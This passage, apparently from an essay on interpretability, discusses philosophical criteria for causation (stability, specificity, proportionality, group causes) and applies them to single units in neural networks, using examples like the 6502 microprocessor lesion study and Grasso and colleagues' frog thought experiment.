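| At least 50 of 100 inputs on | About 8% |
| AND or OR of 10 inputs | 1/512 |

In the XOR row, changing one input always changes the output, but the input has no stable effect because whether it turns the output on or off depends on the other input. The count also gives every setting equal weight, although the settings that occur in use matter most. If the other nine inputs to a ten-input AND gate are nearly always on, the tenth has a stable effect in practice. An experimenter therefore has to vary the inputs and alter other units to find out whether a unit's effect is stable. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B worked on sentences from Wikipedia but failed when an adverb came before the verb, so its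 effect was stable across one kind of change but not another.

Specificity has two meanings in this literature. In one, a cause is specific if it affects one thing and little else, which is what comparisons between tasks measure. In the other, a cause is specific if many different values of the cause produce many different values of the effect, as with a radio's tuning dial but not its power switch. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores Woodward's suggestion that the second sense explains the distinction biologists make between instructive and permissive causes. The presence of a particular protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, but biologists say that it only permits the process.

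A unit could be permissive in the same way. If raising one unit's activation made a model answer in French, the unit would be a cause of the French answer, but other units would still have to determine the words. An experiment that only switched the unit on and off would not show whether it controlled any of the details. Testing that would require trying a range of activations and checking whether the answers differed systematically.

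### Fifty active units out of a hundred

A third criterion, proportionality, concerns how much detail the description of a cause should include. Yablo proposes that a cause should be enough to produce its effect and include nothing the effect didn't require. If a pigeon pecks at any red patch and is shown a crimson one, "it was red" explains the peck better than "it was crimson", because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet patch too.

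Yablo makes this precise using screening off. One candidate cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Proportionality requires that no part of a cause screens it off, and that the cause screens off anything it is part of. A less detailed version of an event counts as part of it, so being red is part of being crimson.

Suppose 100 similar units feed an output that comes on if at least 50 of them are active. On this occasion 60 are active, including unit 7.

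| Description of the cause | Required? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 7 was active | No | No |
| At least 40 units were active | Yes | No |
| At least 50 units were active | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly 60 units were active | No | Yes |
| These particular 60 were active and the other 40 were not | No | Yes |

Unit 7 alone doesn't explain why the output turned on. The output needed at least 50 active units and 60 were active, so it would have turned on without unit 7. The exact pattern of active units is more specific than the explanation needs to be, because about 7 × 10²⁹ patterns would have turned the output on. The explanation that fits the effect is that at least 50 units were active. This fact screens off the exact pattern, meaning that the pattern makes no further difference to the output. Unit 7 still contributed, and its responsibility is 1/11 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

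Under more recent versions of the criterion, a description is judged by what it implies about how the effect depends on its cause. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock discusses a definition by Woodward on which a choice of variable is better if the resulting claims avoid falsity and omission. In Hitchcock's example, a picture falls, and the explanation gives its weight, 32 pounds, and a rule relating weight to falling. Including the exact weight does no harm, because the rule shows which other weights would have made a difference. Similarly, "60 units were active, and the output comes on at 50" is a good explanation, and an engineer can work out from it that switching the output off requires deactivating 11 units.

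Woodward adds a criterion of conditional irrelevance. Once we know how many of the 100 units are active, knowing which ones are active tells us nothing more about the output. This holds only because the units have equal weights. In a trained network, where the weights are unequal, the weighted sum would have to replace the count. The machine learning method causal feature learning builds such summaries by merging detailed states that have the same effect. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* finds Yablo's notion implicit in this method. For the 100 units, the method would merge 2¹⁰⁰ patterns into two classes.

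Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that proportionality criteria can favor explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous. For example, if a backup unit, Z, turns the output on whenever fewer than 50 of the 100 units are active, then "at least 50 were active" is no longer necessary for the output to be on. "At least 50 were active, or Z was on" is both necessary and sufficient, but it is true on every input, so it explains nothing about this one. The remedy is to identify the active route by holding Z at its actual value, off, and then ask how much detail the description needs. Proportionality can therefore improve a causal claim, but a definition of cause is still needed.

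Yablo himself warns against requiring too much proportionality. A stricter rule would require a cause to screen off every other candidate and no candidate to screen off the cause. He calculates that if each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of screening off any other, the chance that none passes is 56 per cent with two candidates and 98 per cent with five. The rule would be especially hard to satisfy in a layered network. Once the next layer's activations are fixed, the 100 units make no further difference to the output, so the rule would disqualify them all. It would disqualify the next layer for the same reason, because fixing the layer after it screens it off too.

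### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's methods to a machine that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It was too slow to play them for long, so Jonas and Kording used starting each game as the behaviour to test.

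"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who reasoned as one might about a brain could conclude that the transistor was specific to that game.

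Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple components such as adders, which add binary digits, and none is specific to a game. Whether a game needs a transistor is only indirect evidence of what the transistor does, and the result is unlikely to carry over to other games. The study also used only three games. If half of all games needed some component, removing it would stop exactly one of three randomly chosen games 3/8 of the time. Jonas and Kording add that they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

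Recording single transistors did not explain the chip either. A few switched in close step with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the researchers knew that none of the examples they showed was directly related to that brightness. They also analysed the whole chip at once, reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but the analysis did not reveal how the processor works. Engineers explain it at an intermediate level, in terms of registers, adders and an instruction decoder. The study therefore does not support the view that the whole system is always the right unit of explanation.

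The argument also doesn't rule out a weaker causal claim. If Donkey Kong fails to start because one transistor is missing, then starting the game did depend on that transistor. But it doesn't follow that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording wrote about brains, and they concede that the analogy between neurons and transistors has limits. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains are more redundant and can reorganise after damage. In simpler animals, some single neurons also have large effects, as certain interneurons do in the worm *C. elegans* and the H1 neuron does in the fly.

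Artificial networks resemble the chip more closely in some ways, since they consist of many similar parts that an experimenter can record and alter at will. But the processor was a general-purpose machine that read its games from memory, so there was no reason for any transistor to specialise in one game. Training adjusts a network's own weights to its tasks, so a unit can specialise. The chip is also more fragile, since about 44 per cent of single removals stopped every game, while removing one neuron from a language model usually does very little. The study is a good reason to distrust a unit's label, but it can't show how many units in a trained network are specialised.

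### Whether groups have causes of their own

The opposite of holism is the view that only single units are causes. Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) call this view causal reductionism and argue against it. A causal reductionist would say that once we know what made neuron A fire and what made neuron B fire, there is nothing left to explain about A and B firing together. Grasso and colleagues reply that this confuses causation with prediction. The causes of each neuron's firing are enough to predict the state of the pair, but they may omit a cause of the two firing together.

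They illustrate this with three imaginary species of frog. The frogs eat small left-bugs and right-bugs, and must jump over super-bugs, each made of a left-bug and a right-bug joined at the tail.

- An F3 frog has three central neurons, one for each kind of bug.
- An F2 frog has only a left-bug neuron and a right-bug neuron. A super-bug makes both fire, and the frog jumps over it.
- An F1 frog has a single central neuron, for either left-bugs or right-bugs. If one frog of each type happens to sit side by side in front of a super-bug, they leap apart and both escape.

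If only single neurons have causes, the whole super-bug is a cause in F3 frogs, where one neuron responds to it, but not in F2 frogs, where its left side makes one neuron fire and its right side makes another fire. Grasso and colleagues find this absurd, because both species detect and avoid super-bugs. They also object that the reductionist gives the same account of an F2 frog as of two F1 frogs that escape by luck.

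Grasso and colleagues instead ask, as Albantakis and colleagues do, whether a group does more than its parts. Separating the two neurons in an F2 frog makes their cause less probable, so Grasso and colleagues count the pair as a mechanism whose cause is the super-bug. Separating the neurons of two F1 frogs doesn't change the probability.

Not every pair of connected neurons passes the test. In another of their examples, two neurons, B and B′, are both on and feed C and C′, where C′ simply copies B′. The result depends on what C computes:

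| C computes | Does the pair C, C′ have a cause of its own? |
|---|---|
| Copy of B | No. C and C′ each have a separate cause |
| AND | No. C's firing alone already shows that both inputs were on |
| XNOR | Yes. C's firing shows only that the inputs matched, and C′'s only that B′ was on |

A reductionist has a good answer to the XNOR case. If the inputs matched and B′ was on, then B was on too, so what the pair shows follows from what each unit shows. In *Integrated Information is not Causation*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) argues more generally that Grasso and colleagues misdescribe reductionism. Reductionists begin with units and their actual interactions rather than with units in isolation, and have never claimed that causes must act one at a time or simply add up. They can therefore distinguish an F2 frog from two F1 frogs by the wiring. Sánchez-Cañizares is not a reductionist himself, and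 thinks a better argument against reductionism would appeal to formal causes, an idea from Aristotle that he takes to explain why a system has its organisation.

Grasso and colleagues also report that larger units can have stronger causes. In a small system they designed, treating the sum of two inputs as a single variable raised the strength of the cause from 0.46 to 0.56 on their measure. Sánchez-Cañizares replies that reductionists can ask why the scale with the highest value should be privileged. A high score is some reason to choose a description, but it doesn't show that the group has causal power beyond that of its connected units.

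For an artificial network, the reductionist is right that the input, the weights and any interventions fix every activation, and therefore everything a group of units does. Both sides would predict the same result for any experiment on the network. They disagree about what to list as a cause, and here Grasso and colleagues have a point. A list of what made each of the 100 units active would omit the most useful fact, which is that at least 50 of them were active. The objection that the units leave nothing for the group to cause relies on the exclusion principle again. It fails for the same reason as before, which is that a group and its members can both be causes.

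### When the single unit is the right answer

Sometimes a single unit is the proportional cause. Suppose the 100 units feed a unit T, which fires if at least 50 of them are active, and the output copies T. T's firing is then necessary and sufficient for the output, although no single unit in the previous layer is. So a cause can be spread over many units in one layer and concentrated in one unit in the next. The closest examples in language models, the name-copying neuron and the true-or-false neuron in two Llama models, are less clear-cut.

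A unit can also be useful for controlling a behaviour even if it is only part of the mechanism and explains little about the rest. Someone who wants to suppress an output needs a unit that reliably changes it with few side effects, but doesn't need to know how the other units produce it.

The claim "this unit caused the output" is warranted for a particular input under four conditions:

1. The claim specifies what about the output it explains, such as a change of answer or a difference in logits, and what activation the unit would otherwise have had.
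2. Giving the unit that activation changes the output, either when later units can respond or when some are held at their actual values. If the output changes only when other units change too, the unit is part of a cause, and the claim should say so.
3. The effect runs along a route that was active on this input, not through a backup or a dormant pathway that the test itself switched on.
4. The effect is large compared with those of similar units.

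Stronger claims need more evidence. To call the unit *the* cause, rather than one of several, a researcher should show that also altering the group or direction it belongs to adds little to the effect. To say that the unit *generally* produces the output, they need to show that the effect is stable across varied inputs and changes to other units. To say that the unit is *for* a behaviour, they need to show that it affects that behaviour much more than other behaviours, in a far wider set of tests than three games. Even this evidence would leave open what the unit computes, since several explanations may fit the same network equally well.
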